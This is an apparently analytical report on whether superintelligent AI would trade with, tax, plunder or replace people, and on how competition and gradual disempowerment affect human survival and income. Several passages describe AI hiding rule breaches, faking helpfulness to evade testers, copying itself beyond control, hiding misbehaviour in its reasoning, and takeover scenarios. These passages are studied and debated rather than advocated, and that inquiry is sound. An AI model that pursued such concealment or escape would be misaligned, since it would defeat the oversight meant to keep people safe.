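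Salib and Goldstein admit that giving AIs rights could make things worse. An AI might trade peacefully, use its earnings to become far stronger, and attack once it had nothing left to fear or gain from people. So they would attach duties to the rights. AIs might have to record how they use computing power, and they could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much the breach helped the AI escape control, even if it had done no harm yet. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, since that would hurt the AI more than it would hurt people.

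These measures seem sensible for AI that people can still monitor and punish. They would be least reliable against an AI that was close to escaping control, because it would have the most to gain from hiding a breach and the best chance of getting away with it. Salib and Goldstein accept that if the first AI that people consider for rights is already too strong, humanity will die whether or not it grants them.

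### What if people cannot punish the AI?

Thompson is more hopeful about an AI that people cannot punish, but he begins with one that they can. In his example, an AI that makes paperclips can buy the zinc it needs or steal it. The AI does best if it steals and people do nothing, and worst if it steals and they punish it, so it will trade if it expects punishment. People will punish it only if doing so harms them less than putting up with the theft. Threatening to shut down the whole internet, for example, won't deter small thefts, because the AI can see that a shutdown would hurt people more than the thefts do.

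Next, Thompson considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can't stop the local AI from robbing them, but they can move to another AI's territory and take some of their productive capacity with them. A patient AI will therefore take only part of what they have, to keep them from leaving. This protection fails if people can't leave or if the AIs agree not to compete.

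Thompson then considers a case without rivals, in which a single AI dominates everyone and people have no choices left. He borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an interest in his subjects' prosperity because he lives off what they produce. If the AI seizes everything this year, people will have little reason to produce much next year.

Let S be what the AI gets by plundering people in the first period, and s the smaller amount it can take in each later period, when they produce less. Let T be what it can take every period as a tax that leaves people willing to keep working. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values one unit in the next period compared with one unit now, so a more patient AI has a higher δ.

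Taxing for ever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T ÷ (1 − δ)

Plundering is worth

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs ÷ (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good when

T ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI could take today by plundering. The left-hand side is what it would lose in the next period as a result, discounted for the wait. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the condition becomes 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI taxes people if δ is at least 0.5. The same formula covers the case with rivals if s stands for what the AI can still take after people have fled.

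Thompson thinks a superintelligence would easily be patient enough, because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. He warns that training AI to care only about the near future, which some researchers suggest as a safety measure, might encourage it to plunder. But even an AI that could live indefinitely would have good reason to grab what it could now if it expected a rival to overthrow it next year.

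In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to take from people and has no stake in what happens to them afterwards. He adapts a model that the economist Peter Leeson developed to explain trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If people expect robbery, they can produce just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing to steal. An AI that wants more must pay in advance for goods that don't exist yet. Suppose the goods are worth 4 to the AI, and it could get 3 by doing something else instead. It will pay if it values goods delivered later at least 75 per cent as much as goods delivered today.

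This bargain depends on people being able to refuse to work. Thompson discusses slavery separately and argues that a patient AI would at least keep its slaves healthy and productive. But an AI that could force people to work would have much less reason to pay them in advance.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions together: people can't impose credible sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. That conclusion is too strong, because in all these cases the AI wants something that people produce. He briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, and suggests that they might pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could pay it with.

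### Does comparative advantage keep people useful?

Thompson expects people to stay useful because of comparative advantage, as do Salib and Goldstein. Under this principle, someone who is better at everything can still gain by leaving some of the work to others. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

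In the same way, an AI that only wanted to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better. Unlike Alice, it wouldn't run short of time, because it could copy itself. It would more likely run short of chips or energy. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring them. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein say an AI short of it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

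They hope that a more powerful AI would solve this problem, for example by building fusion reactors, and would then be short only of chips. But making and running chips also takes energy, land and materials, so an AI that always wants more chips will always have some use for more of those too.

Comparative advantage means that two parties can gain by trading, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger party would rather trade than take. Suppose a plot of land feeds a worker whose output is worth 3 to an AI, and the same plot covered in solar panels would power machines whose output is worth 10. The worker may still have a comparative advantage in something, but the AI gains 7 by taking the land. If the worker owned the land and the AI respected that, he could live on the rent even if his wages had fallen to almost nothing, so his survival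 would depend almost entirely on his property rights.

Horses were in the position of a worker without property, since they had no land of their own to live on. Farmers who bought tractors could still have found jobs for their horses, but a horse needs feed, pasture and care. Once these cost more than the horse's work was worth, most farmers stopped keeping horses.

Another common comparison is with ants, which people don't trade with either. Grace has argued that this is mainly because people can't communicate with ants, which could do useful jobs such as cleaning pipes if they understood what people wanted. AI and people can talk to each other, which weakens the comparison. But communication doesn't solve the problem of upkeep, since farmers replaced their horses even though they could tell them what to do well enough.

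### Adding replacement to Thompson's model

In Thompson's model, the dominant AI can trade, plunder or tax, but it can't replace people with something more productive. The extension below, which is this report's own, adds that option.

Suppose the AI can pay a one-off cost K to remove people and build machines in their place. From then on it receives R in every period, where R includes whatever it can make with the land, energy and materials that people had been using. Replacing people is worth R ÷ (1 − δ) − K, and taxing them is worth T ÷ (1 − δ). Replacement is better when

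R − T > K(1 − δ)

As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so a very patient AI will accept almost any one-off loss for a small permanent improvement. With the earlier values of S, T and s, and with R = 7 and K = 20, replacement beats taxation if δ is above 0.95.

| Discount factor δ | Value of plunder | Value of taxing | Value of replacing | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
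| 0.3 | 10.9 | 8.6 | −10 | Plunders |
| 0.9 | 28 | 60 | 50 | Taxes |
| 0.99 | 208 | 600 | 680 | Replaces |

With these numbers, people are safe only from an AI that is moderately patient. If a superintelligence would take the long view, as Thompson argues, that can therefore make people less safe. But if R is less than T, the AI never gains by replacing people, however patient it is. This requires that leaving resources with people remain more valuable to the AI than using them for anything it could build, and better technology would tend to raise R and lower K.

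AI could replace people as workers without killing them. The sunlight calculation in the previous section suggests that an AI with access to space could spare them while giving up very little. But an AI with no concern for people would need some other reason to give up even that much.

### Would AIs protect human property to protect their own?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs would have a reason to respect people's property even if people were of no use to them. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. In his view, people could live entirely on income from land, shares and other property. AIs would leave that property alone because each AI would also own things and would worry about being robbed next if AIs robbed people.

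His example is Alaska, where the property outside federal ownership is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution, take it all and easily win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, and people who fear losing what they own stop working and investing. He also points to the Bolsheviks, who nationalised industry and seized grain after the Russian Revolution. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he tells the host, Daniel Filan, that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so those figures overstate the effect of the seizures alone.

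Filan objects that people in Assadi's scenario, unlike Alaskans, do no useful work. AIs might therefore agree to take property only from those who produce nothing, and a productive AI would have nothing to fear from that rule. Assadi replies that productive AIs may later become obsolete. If AI keeps improving, the weakest systems will eventually be as useless as people, so they won't want a rule that would let others take their property.

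This reply is good if old AIs become obsolete while still owning things, but weaker if they can keep upgrading themselves. Assadi suggests that people might be able to upgrade themselves too, but Filan points out that an AI's workings are much easier to inspect and alter than a brain's. AIs could also agree to rob only humans, which would threaten no AI because even an obsolete AI would never become human. Assadi doubts that AIs would naturally unite against people, since most ways of dividing the world into two groups don't lead to war. He thinks denying AIs rights would make them more likely to unite this way, as slavery has led to revolts in which slaves massacred free people.

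The economist Robin Hanson made a similar case in 2009. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and mainly needs the locals to respect the law, whether or not they share his values. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson says robots who had grown powerful gradually and lawfully would have no more reason to exterminate people than people now have to exterminate everyone over 100. Planning to kill one group would alarm other groups, disrupt their dealings with the targeted group and invite retaliation.

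One difference is that most people hope to grow old, and many love someone who is already old. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* also objects to Hanson that an AI sharing a person's values would in principle be far better for that person than one that merely traded with them. That is a good reason to prefer alignment if developers can achieve it, but Hanson's proposal could still matter if they can't.

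Assadi says his argument fails if a single AI quickly becomes stronger than everyone else combined, because there would be no other AIs whose trust it needed. He puts the chance of an explosion in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent. Progress would speed itself up only if software efficiency doubled more than once each time total research effort doubled. Assadi thinks it's about as likely as not that this has been happening in recent years, but the supply of chips and data was growing too, and it wouldn't keep up during a sudden explosion. He admits that the evidence is very noisy.

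At the start of 2026, he also expected a long period of cooperation because AI's abilities were so uneven. It could solve olympiad problems but still struggled to book a flight. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so that period may be shorter than he expected.

His argument also fails if AIs become so good at coordinating that they no longer need ordinary property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts that this would happen completely. For example, AIs could jointly build another AI to enforce their agreements, but one party might hide a back door in it. When Filan suggests that AIs might make some leap in coordination that people can't follow or even imagine, Assadi calls the argument "pretty reasonable" but replies that people already live alongside organisations far more sophisticated than they are, and that Amazon, for example, doesn't seize the stock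 of a man selling ice cream on the beach.

### What conquest suggests

The ice-cream seller and Amazon are subject to the same courts. Strong and weak societies have often met without such protection, with varied results. In AXRP's interview, Assadi describes how the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the land into pasture, until an adviser named Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the population instead. In terms of the model above, the farmers survived because taxing their work was worth more than replacing them with pasture. Their survival is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to people whose work was not valuable.

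Tasmania is the closest Assadi comes to finding a case where total dispossession was rational. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and in his account its small population gradually lost much of its technology. British settlers arrived in the 19th century, killed many of the inhabitants in a short war and removed most of the survivors. Assadi says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities who could make a deal. He also says they died out, but many Aboriginal Tasmanians today trace their descent to survivors. The settlers wanted land for grazing and had little use for the Tasmanians' labour, so the case fits the replacement model closely.

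Assadi concludes that a gradual arrival of AI would be much safer than a sudden encounter with a separate and very powerful society of AIs. The history of the Cherokees makes this conclusion less reassuring. They took up modern farming, set up a government much like the American one and made treaties with the United States. Settlers moved onto their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson's government forced the Cherokees to move to Oklahoma. Assadi calls this treatment irrational, because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises and made later wars costlier.

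Even if he is right about the costs, they came too late to help the Cherokees. Filan raises a similar worry about AI. Each system might have only a small chance of breaking the rules, but once one did, the others would have less reason to follow them. Assadi suggests that AIs might police one another to prevent this. That would protect people only if the other AIs were strong enough to stop the offender and thought human property worth defending.

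## Would competition among AI systems favour those that help people?

The arguments from trade and law are about what could restrain an AI with a given set of goals. But companies keep replacing their AI systems, and they copy some kinds far more than others. Even if the first superintelligences treated people well, competition could gradually replace them with systems that didn't.

### Why selection might favour selfish AI

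Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may come to dominate AI development whatever developers intend, and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

He supports the first premise with three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require DNA, so AI systems can meet them too. AI systems differ because companies adapt them to different jobs, new versions build on old ones, and companies imitate whatever sells.

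For the second premise, suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. By "selfish" Hendrycks means that a system behaves in ways that spread it at others' expense, whether or not it has selfish intentions.

Animals often help each other, but Hendrycks doubts that their reasons for doing so would make AIs protect people. Animals help relatives because they share genes, and something similar would lead AIs to favour other AIs. Animals also return favours, but people would have little to offer an AI far more capable than they are.

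He doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. Training could reward better behaviour, developers could build something like a conscience into AI systems, and regulators or coalitions of AIs could hold selfish systems back. He expects each safeguard to have gaps, so he wants to use several at once.

### Does breeding count as natural selection?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have produced meek, obedient dogs by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. Which traits spread depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to develop, copy and discard. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral", copying itself and competing for resources without human supervision.

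This is a good objection to the step from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness, but it is weaker against the example of the AI that avoids getting caught. A company that picks the most profitable AI is acting as a breeder. But a dog breeder can see whether a dog bites, while the company may not know that its profits come from breaking the law. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) similarly argues that testers can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss a catastrophic failure that happens very rarely.

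They also think feral AI is closer than Boudry does. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. An incomplete attempt to wipe out such systems could make things worse, because the copies best at evading it would survive, much as resistant bacteria survive antibiotics.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry agrees that people might never get rid of feral AI completely, but he expects a long arms race rather than extinction. People have fought computer viruses for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He admits in a footnote that early humans were an exception, since they drove several species of large animals to extinction, but he thinks feral AIs would differ because they would have to compete with tame ones.

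Superintelligence seems closer to the exception than to the rule. A parasite that kills off its hosts dies with them, but humans could live without the animals they wiped out. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether feral AI would still need people.

### Would machines remake Earth to suit themselves?

The systems theorist Forrest Landry and the writer Remmelt Ellen go further than Hendrycks. They argue that people could not coexist for ever with machines able to maintain and reproduce themselves, however well designers had aligned the first ones. They call the process substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the physical stuff that machines consist of. *The convergent dynamic we missed* sets out three premises:

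1. Control systems can't correct most of the effects that interacting machine parts have on their surroundings.
2. Some of those effects help the parts that caused them to last or to spread, so the effects build up.
3. Machine parts need different conditions from people.

*Substrate Needs Convergence* argues that machines would gradually change Earth to suit machines until people could no longer live there. Machine parts that happen to change their surroundings in their own favour would become more common, so this process, unlike instrumental convergence, doesn't require an AI to have goals. The paper concludes that the only safe course is not to build AGI.

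The third premise is plausible, since machines don't need oxygen or food. The first two are more doubtful. A control system only has to correct the effects that would eventually make Earth uninhabitable. Selection also needs competing variants, and a single AI or a close alliance of AIs might suppress unauthorised copying much as an immune system attacks tumours. Defenders of the argument reply that immune systems sometimes fail, and that over a long period one failure could be enough.

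That reply works if the risk of failure stays roughly constant. If control has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. But suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a twentieth every year, as people and well-behaved AIs get better at preventing failures. The yearly risks then never add up to more than 20 per cent, and control has about an 82 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Landry and Ellen's three premises don't rule out such a fall, so they don't show that coexistence is impossible.

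### How repairs could reward helpful AI

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines this idea with a mathematical model and finds that dependence isn't enough. Suppose one AI helps people, who prosper and buy more computing power for every AI. Systems that didn't help gain just as much, without the burden of helping. Helpfulness spreads only if people give more to the systems that help them.

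In the model, people can do this by repairing AI systems. Copies of an AI that share the same software and infrastructure form a lineage, and a fault in what they share can disable all of them at once. During each normal cycle of training and deployment, a copy either helps people or puts everything into making more copies. Helping slows the lineage's growth, but after a shared failure people prefer to repair the copies that helped them.

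| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Chance of a shared failure in any one cycle |
| c | Share of its growth that a copy gives up by helping people |
| s | Chance that people repair a helpful copy (they repair an unhelpful one with chance 1 − s) |
| r = 2s − 1 | How much likelier people are to repair a helpful copy than an unhelpful one |
| h_H | Copies that survive into the next cycle for each one that people repair |
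| h_A | Copies that survive for each existing one through the lineage's own repairs |

Suppose a share f of a lineage's copies help people, and an unhelpful copy turns into m copies in a normal cycle. The whole lineage then grows in a normal cycle by a factor of

m(1 − fc)

After a shared failure, its size changes by a factor of

(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H

Growth compounds, so the lineage that wins in the long run has the highest average logarithm of these factors:

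p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

At the best value of f, a little more help gains as much after failures as it loses in normal cycles:

p r h_H ÷ [(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H] = (1 − p)c ÷ (1 − fc)

Solving for f gives

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The formula applies only if s is above one half. Otherwise people don't favour helpful copies, and selection favours giving no help.

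The term p/c is the value of helpfulness as insurance, which is higher when failures are common and helping takes few resources. The term with 1 − s is subtracted because people sometimes repair unhelpful copies by mistake. The term with h_A/h_H is subtracted because self-repair makes human repair less valuable.

### A worked example

Suppose a shared failure happens in one cycle out of fifty (p = 0.02), helping reduces a copy's growth by a tenth (c = 0.10), and people never repair the wrong copies (s = 1, so r = 1). If the lineage can't repair itself, selection favours having a fifth of its copies help people (f = 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 0.20).

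The table shows why, over fifty cycles with one failure. It gives each lineage's size as a percentage of what it would be if helping took no resources and people repaired every copy.

| Copies that help | Left after the cost of helping in 49 normal cycles | Repaired after the failure | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 61% | 10% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 37% | 20% | 7.4% |
| 30% | 22% | 30% | 6.7% |
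| All | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |

The lineage with no helpful copies outgrows all the others until a failure occurs, and then it dies out. The lineage in which every copy helps survives the failure intact, but it is tiny by then.

If the lineage can repair itself a tenth as well as people can (h_A/h_H = 0.1), the helpful share falls to 0.20 − 0.98 × 0.1, or about 0.10. It reaches zero when the ratio is about 0.204, so selection can favour no help at all even when people are nearly five times as good at repairs as the AI. Mistakes also lower the share, which falls to zero even without self-repair once s drops below about 0.86.

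### How much help do people need?

Selection could favour some helpfulness but too little for people to survive. In Lo and Zhao's model, the growth rate of the human population is

own growth + exposure × [f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm]

Own growth is how fast the population would grow without AI. Exposure rises as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. Benefit and harm are the effects of helpful and unhelpful AI activity for each unit of exposure. If exposure can rise without limit, people's own growth eventually makes no difference, and the helpful share they need is

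harm ÷ (benefit + harm)

If helpful activity does as much good as unhelpful activity does harm, people need half of all activity to be helpful. If helpful activity does nearly six times as much good, 15 per cent is enough. People also need less help if exposure has a ceiling, because their own growth then offsets some of the harm.

This share is the coexistence threshold, provided that AI can outgrow the human population even without human repairs. Both populations grow if selection favours a share of helpful copies above the threshold, but the human population shrinks towards zero if the favoured share is below it. In the worked example with self-repair, helpfulness persists in about 10 per cent of copies, so people would still decline if they needed 15 per cent. The share of helpful copies falls below 15 per cent once self-repair becomes about a twentieth as good as human repair.

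People are safer if AI can't repair itself at all. If the human population fell, people could repair fewer AI systems, so failures would reduce the number of AIs faster, which would limit the harm. The human population could still suffer badly, but in the model AI could not drive it to zero.

### How people could lose this protection

A lineage of AI systems can protect itself from failures by helping people or by investing in its own repair systems. AI systems could become better at repairing themselves, and once self-repair gives more protection than helping people for the same resources, selection favours switching to it entirely. The lineage could then suddenly stop helping people.

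Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, doubling the number of copies halves the repair each one receives. In the worked example, if self-repair starts out a twentieth as good as human repair, the helpful share falls to zero after the AI population doubles a little more than twice. This matters most for repairs that use up hardware, energy or staff time, since one software patch can fix any number of copies.

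Checking which AIs behaved well takes effort, but everyone can enjoy the results, so people could also leave the work of rewarding good systems to others. In the model, if everyone benefits equally, the people who check have fewer descendants and eventually disappear. If they keep some of the benefit for themselves, the practice can survive, but only if enough people already do it to make AI noticeably more helpful.

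This is one of the less realistic parts of the model, because it treats checking as a trait people inherit. Societies already use taxes to pay for food inspectors and air-accident investigators. But the problem would remain between countries, since each government would be tempted to let the others pay.

Lo and Zhao also simulate a race between the human and AI populations, in which people's ability to repair AI grows with their population. At the start, people can do too little repair work, so the share of AI copies that help them is below the 32 per cent they need. If the human population grows fast enough, its repairs become more valuable, more copies help, and the population grows further. If AI multiplies first, the human population shrinks, its repairs become less valuable, and even fewer copies help.

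With p = 0.10, c = 0.20, s = 0.98 and h_A = 0.5, humans won 52 per cent of 1,000 runs within 10 human generations, or roughly 250 to 300 years. Winning meant that the helpful share rose above 32 per cent. All runs started from the same position and differed only in when failures happened. One run that humans won had five failures in the first generation, compared with one failure in a run that they lost. Frequent early failures kept AI numbers down while people's ability to repair AI caught up.

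### What do these numbers measure?

These values are all assumptions. Nobody has measured how often a fault disables a whole lineage, or how AI activity affects human population growth, so the 52 per cent is only the result for these values and should not be read as a forecast.

Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges that they call illustrative. Selection favoured enough help in only 2.4 per cent of them, even assuming no self-repair. With much more favourable ranges, the figure was 99.7 per cent. Because the result depends so much on the ranges chosen, neither figure can serve as a probability.

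The model is more useful for comparing incentives. Repairs after rare failures give AI systems only a weak reason to help. When people also gave the systems they preferred a bonus equal to a fifth of an unhelpful copy's normal growth, selection favoured enough help in 36.4 per cent of combinations. If the extra reward for helpful copies at least makes up for what they lose by helping, selection favours a lineage in which every copy helps, however rare failures are.

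Other results depend on the model's assumption that copies in a lineage act independently, so that some help and others don't. But copies with the same software might all behave alike, which would make a lineage entirely helpful or entirely unhelpful. In the worked example, selection would then favour unhelpful lineages once self-repair was just 0.6 per cent as good as human repair.

The model also assumes that AIs don't plan ahead. It defines a "helpful" copy by what the copy does, whatever its goals are. A superintelligence might work out how people choose which systems to repair, and behave well only until it could repair itself.

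### Could people keep control instead?

For now, people can also refuse to run or copy AI systems that behave badly. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty on the growth of any system that testers judge unhelpful. In their example, testers misjudge one system in ten. Helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking helpfulness by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Systems that fake or escape avoid the penalty, but testers sometimes penalise genuinely helpful ones by mistake.

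| Penalty | Growth if openly unhelpful | Growth if helpful | Growth if faking | Growth if escaping | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Open unhelpfulness |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Genuine help |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Faking |

With these numbers, genuine help spreads only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. More accurate testing would widen that range, but harsher penalties can backfire. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which strong penalties for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning taught the model to hide the misbehaviour.

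Müller and colleagues want people to control all AI reproduction. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that they think this control must be "absolute and complete". Such control would stop selection from favouring systems that escape it, but it's hard to see how anyone could guarantee it for systems that can already copy themselves.

Control might also make AI helpful only temporarily. Suppose control ends, people don't reward helping, and helping leaves a lineage 5 per cent smaller after each cycle than it would otherwise be. After fifty cycles, or 25 years if each cycle takes six months, a fully helpful lineage would shrink to about 8 per cent of its former size relative to an unhelpful one. If people had already eliminated every unhelpful lineage, the decline would begin only when new unhelpful variants appeared, so people would have to keep preventing those as well.

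People could also gradually lose the ability to exercise control. Lo and Zhao assume that staying able to manage without AI lowers a person's reproductive success and helps only when AI fails. In their model, the share of people who stay independent equals the chance of AI failing in a human generation divided by the proportion of reproductive success lost by staying independent. If the chance is 3 per cent and the loss is 30 per cent, a tenth of people stay independent. If AI becomes ten times more reliable, the share falls to one in a hundred.

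## Could people lose power and income without any conflict?

People could lose most of their influence even if no AI system fought or disobeyed them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people largely because they couldn't run without them. As AI takes over the work, that reason for serving people disappears.

### Why institutions have served people

A company that needs workers has to pay them, and workers spend their pay, so other companies make what workers want to buy. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies no longer have to compete for staff. People who earn less also buy less, and companies can turn to richer customers, including businesses that AI systems run.

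Governments need taxes, officials and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on wages does better when its citizens are healthy and educated, and it has to worry about strikes. Rulers also depend on soldiers and police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI companies and kept order with machines could withstand a general strike.

Culture has also depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. A creed that persuaded its followers to stop growing food would soon have died out with them. AI systems can write, perform and keep people company, so they could keep spreading an idea even if it ruined everyone who believed it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson disputes much of the paper but accepts this point.

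Losses in one area can weaken people's defences in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising that make further replacement easier. A remedy for a loss in one area can also weaken people's position in another. If the government makes up for lost wages with a monthly payment, people have an income again, but they depend for it on a government that needs them less than before.

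Oil states are a partial precedent. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, points to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments earn most of their income from oil rather than their citizens' work. The paper goes too far in claiming that most people in such countries live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Norway also has a lot of oil, yet it is a democracy with a generous welfare state. It was a democracy before it found oil, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter a lot. That supports the paper's advice to pass taxes on AI early, while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens.

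### Why obedient AI would not prevent it

Suppose a supermarket's owners ask an AI to raise profits, and a minister asks another AI to draft regulations quickly. Both AIs do what they are asked. The supermarket dismisses its buyers and managers, and the minister stops consulting officials who used to raise awkward objections. If thousands of organisations do the same, people end up with far less influence, although nobody asked for this. An owner who refuses to replace staff with AI may lose business to one who does.

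Sienicki and Sienicki point out, though, that people routinely delegate decisions without losing power, because they can still change the rules or take the authority back. Shareholders let others run a company from day to day, but they can sack its directors. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have lost both their influence and any realistic way of restoring it. They could lose the ability to restore it by forgetting how to manage without AI, as most people do in Lo and Zhao's model when AI becomes very reliable.

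The early stages might also be hard to recognise. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will probably compete with other people who have AI assistants before they compete directly with AI agents. Some people would still win at that stage, and they would have little reason to complain.

### What limits pay

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if AI could do every kind of work and computing power kept growing. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council for Anthropic. In his model, an employer won't pay a person more than it would cost to have AI do the same work:

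highest hourly pay = price of one hour on a chip × chip-hours needed to do an hour of the person's work

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $40 an hour and a chip rents for $3 an hour. If an AI needs 20 chip-hours to do an hour of his work, it costs $60, and he keeps his job and his pay. If better software then cuts that to 10 chip-hours, the AI costs $30, and he can keep his job only if he accepts $30 an hour or less.

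His pay doesn't fall to zero, because chips have other uses. Each hour he works frees ten chips for an hour of other work, which is worth $30. But this limit doesn't depend on what he needs to live on. If the software improved until one chip could match his output, his work would be worth $3 an hour.

Some jobs might stay entirely human. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands or becomes ever more expensive, so AI eventually takes on all of it, sometimes alongside people. Supplementary work doesn't hold growth back, and people may keep some of it, but their wages for it won't keep rising forever. If a performer's pay rose above the cost of the computing that could replace her, it would be cheaper to replace her.

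People's share of income can collapse without any cut in pay. Suppose 100 million workers can each do the work of ten chips, and chips still rent for $3 an hour. In the model's long run, that price stays constant because total output grows at the same rate as computing power.

| | 1 billion chips | 100 billion chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay per worker | $30 | $30 |
| All workers' pay per hour | $3 billion | $3 billion |
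| Income from chips per hour | $3 billion | $300 billion |
| Workers' share of total income | 50% | 1% |

The economy grows about fiftyfold, and workers gain nothing from it through their work. How soon anything like this might happen is much less clear. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹ operations a second and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, which would make the computers equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The comparison is crude because AI doesn't have to imitate a brain to do a job, but it suggests that computing power would have to grow enormously before human work became a negligible share of all work.

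Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce things the old way and earn their old wages. Individual workers, like the bookkeeper, could still earn less.

As Restrepo acknowledges, this argument fails if AI companies can outbid the zone for land or energy it needs. He thinks the danger is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he says, wages and rents combined would still rise. But that gain could go to landowners rather than tenants. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, takes the possibility of starvation wages more seriously. Horses lost their pasture to tractors, which suggests he is right to do so.

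The speed of the change also matters. If chips are the main constraint, wages adjust gradually as companies build more of them. If software is the main constraint, people whose work AI can't yet do may earn a large wage premium for a while, then lose it all at once when somebody solves the last software problem.

### Living off capital

In the economy with 100 billion chips, each worker would own a thousand if the chips were divided equally. Those chips would bring in $3,000 an hour, before the cost of electricity and repairs, and most people would hardly miss their $30 wage. If one per cent of the population owned every chip, the other 99 per cent would have only the $30 wage.

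Automation can widen inequality well before anything so extreme happens. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) argue that economists have focused too much on wage inequality, because new technology also raises the income of people who own capital.

For most of history, there was a limit to how far inequality could grow. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain that hammers become less valuable when there aren't enough hands to use them. An owner who kept buying hammers would earn less on each, while workers' labour became more valuable. They think this is why the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to say that inequality tends to rise indefinitely unless wars or heavy redistribution interrupt it. But robots don't need hands to use them, so after full automation he might be right. The rich save more and often find better investments. If two equal fortunes grow at 8 and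 5 per cent a year, one is about four times the other after fifty years, and about seventeen times after a century.

Trammell and Patel see a worldwide progressive tax on capital as nearly the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The economist Brian Albrecht disagrees in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), noting that their argument treats many separate questions as one, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions a more basic assumption of the forecast, that the world will go on supporting human beings at all.

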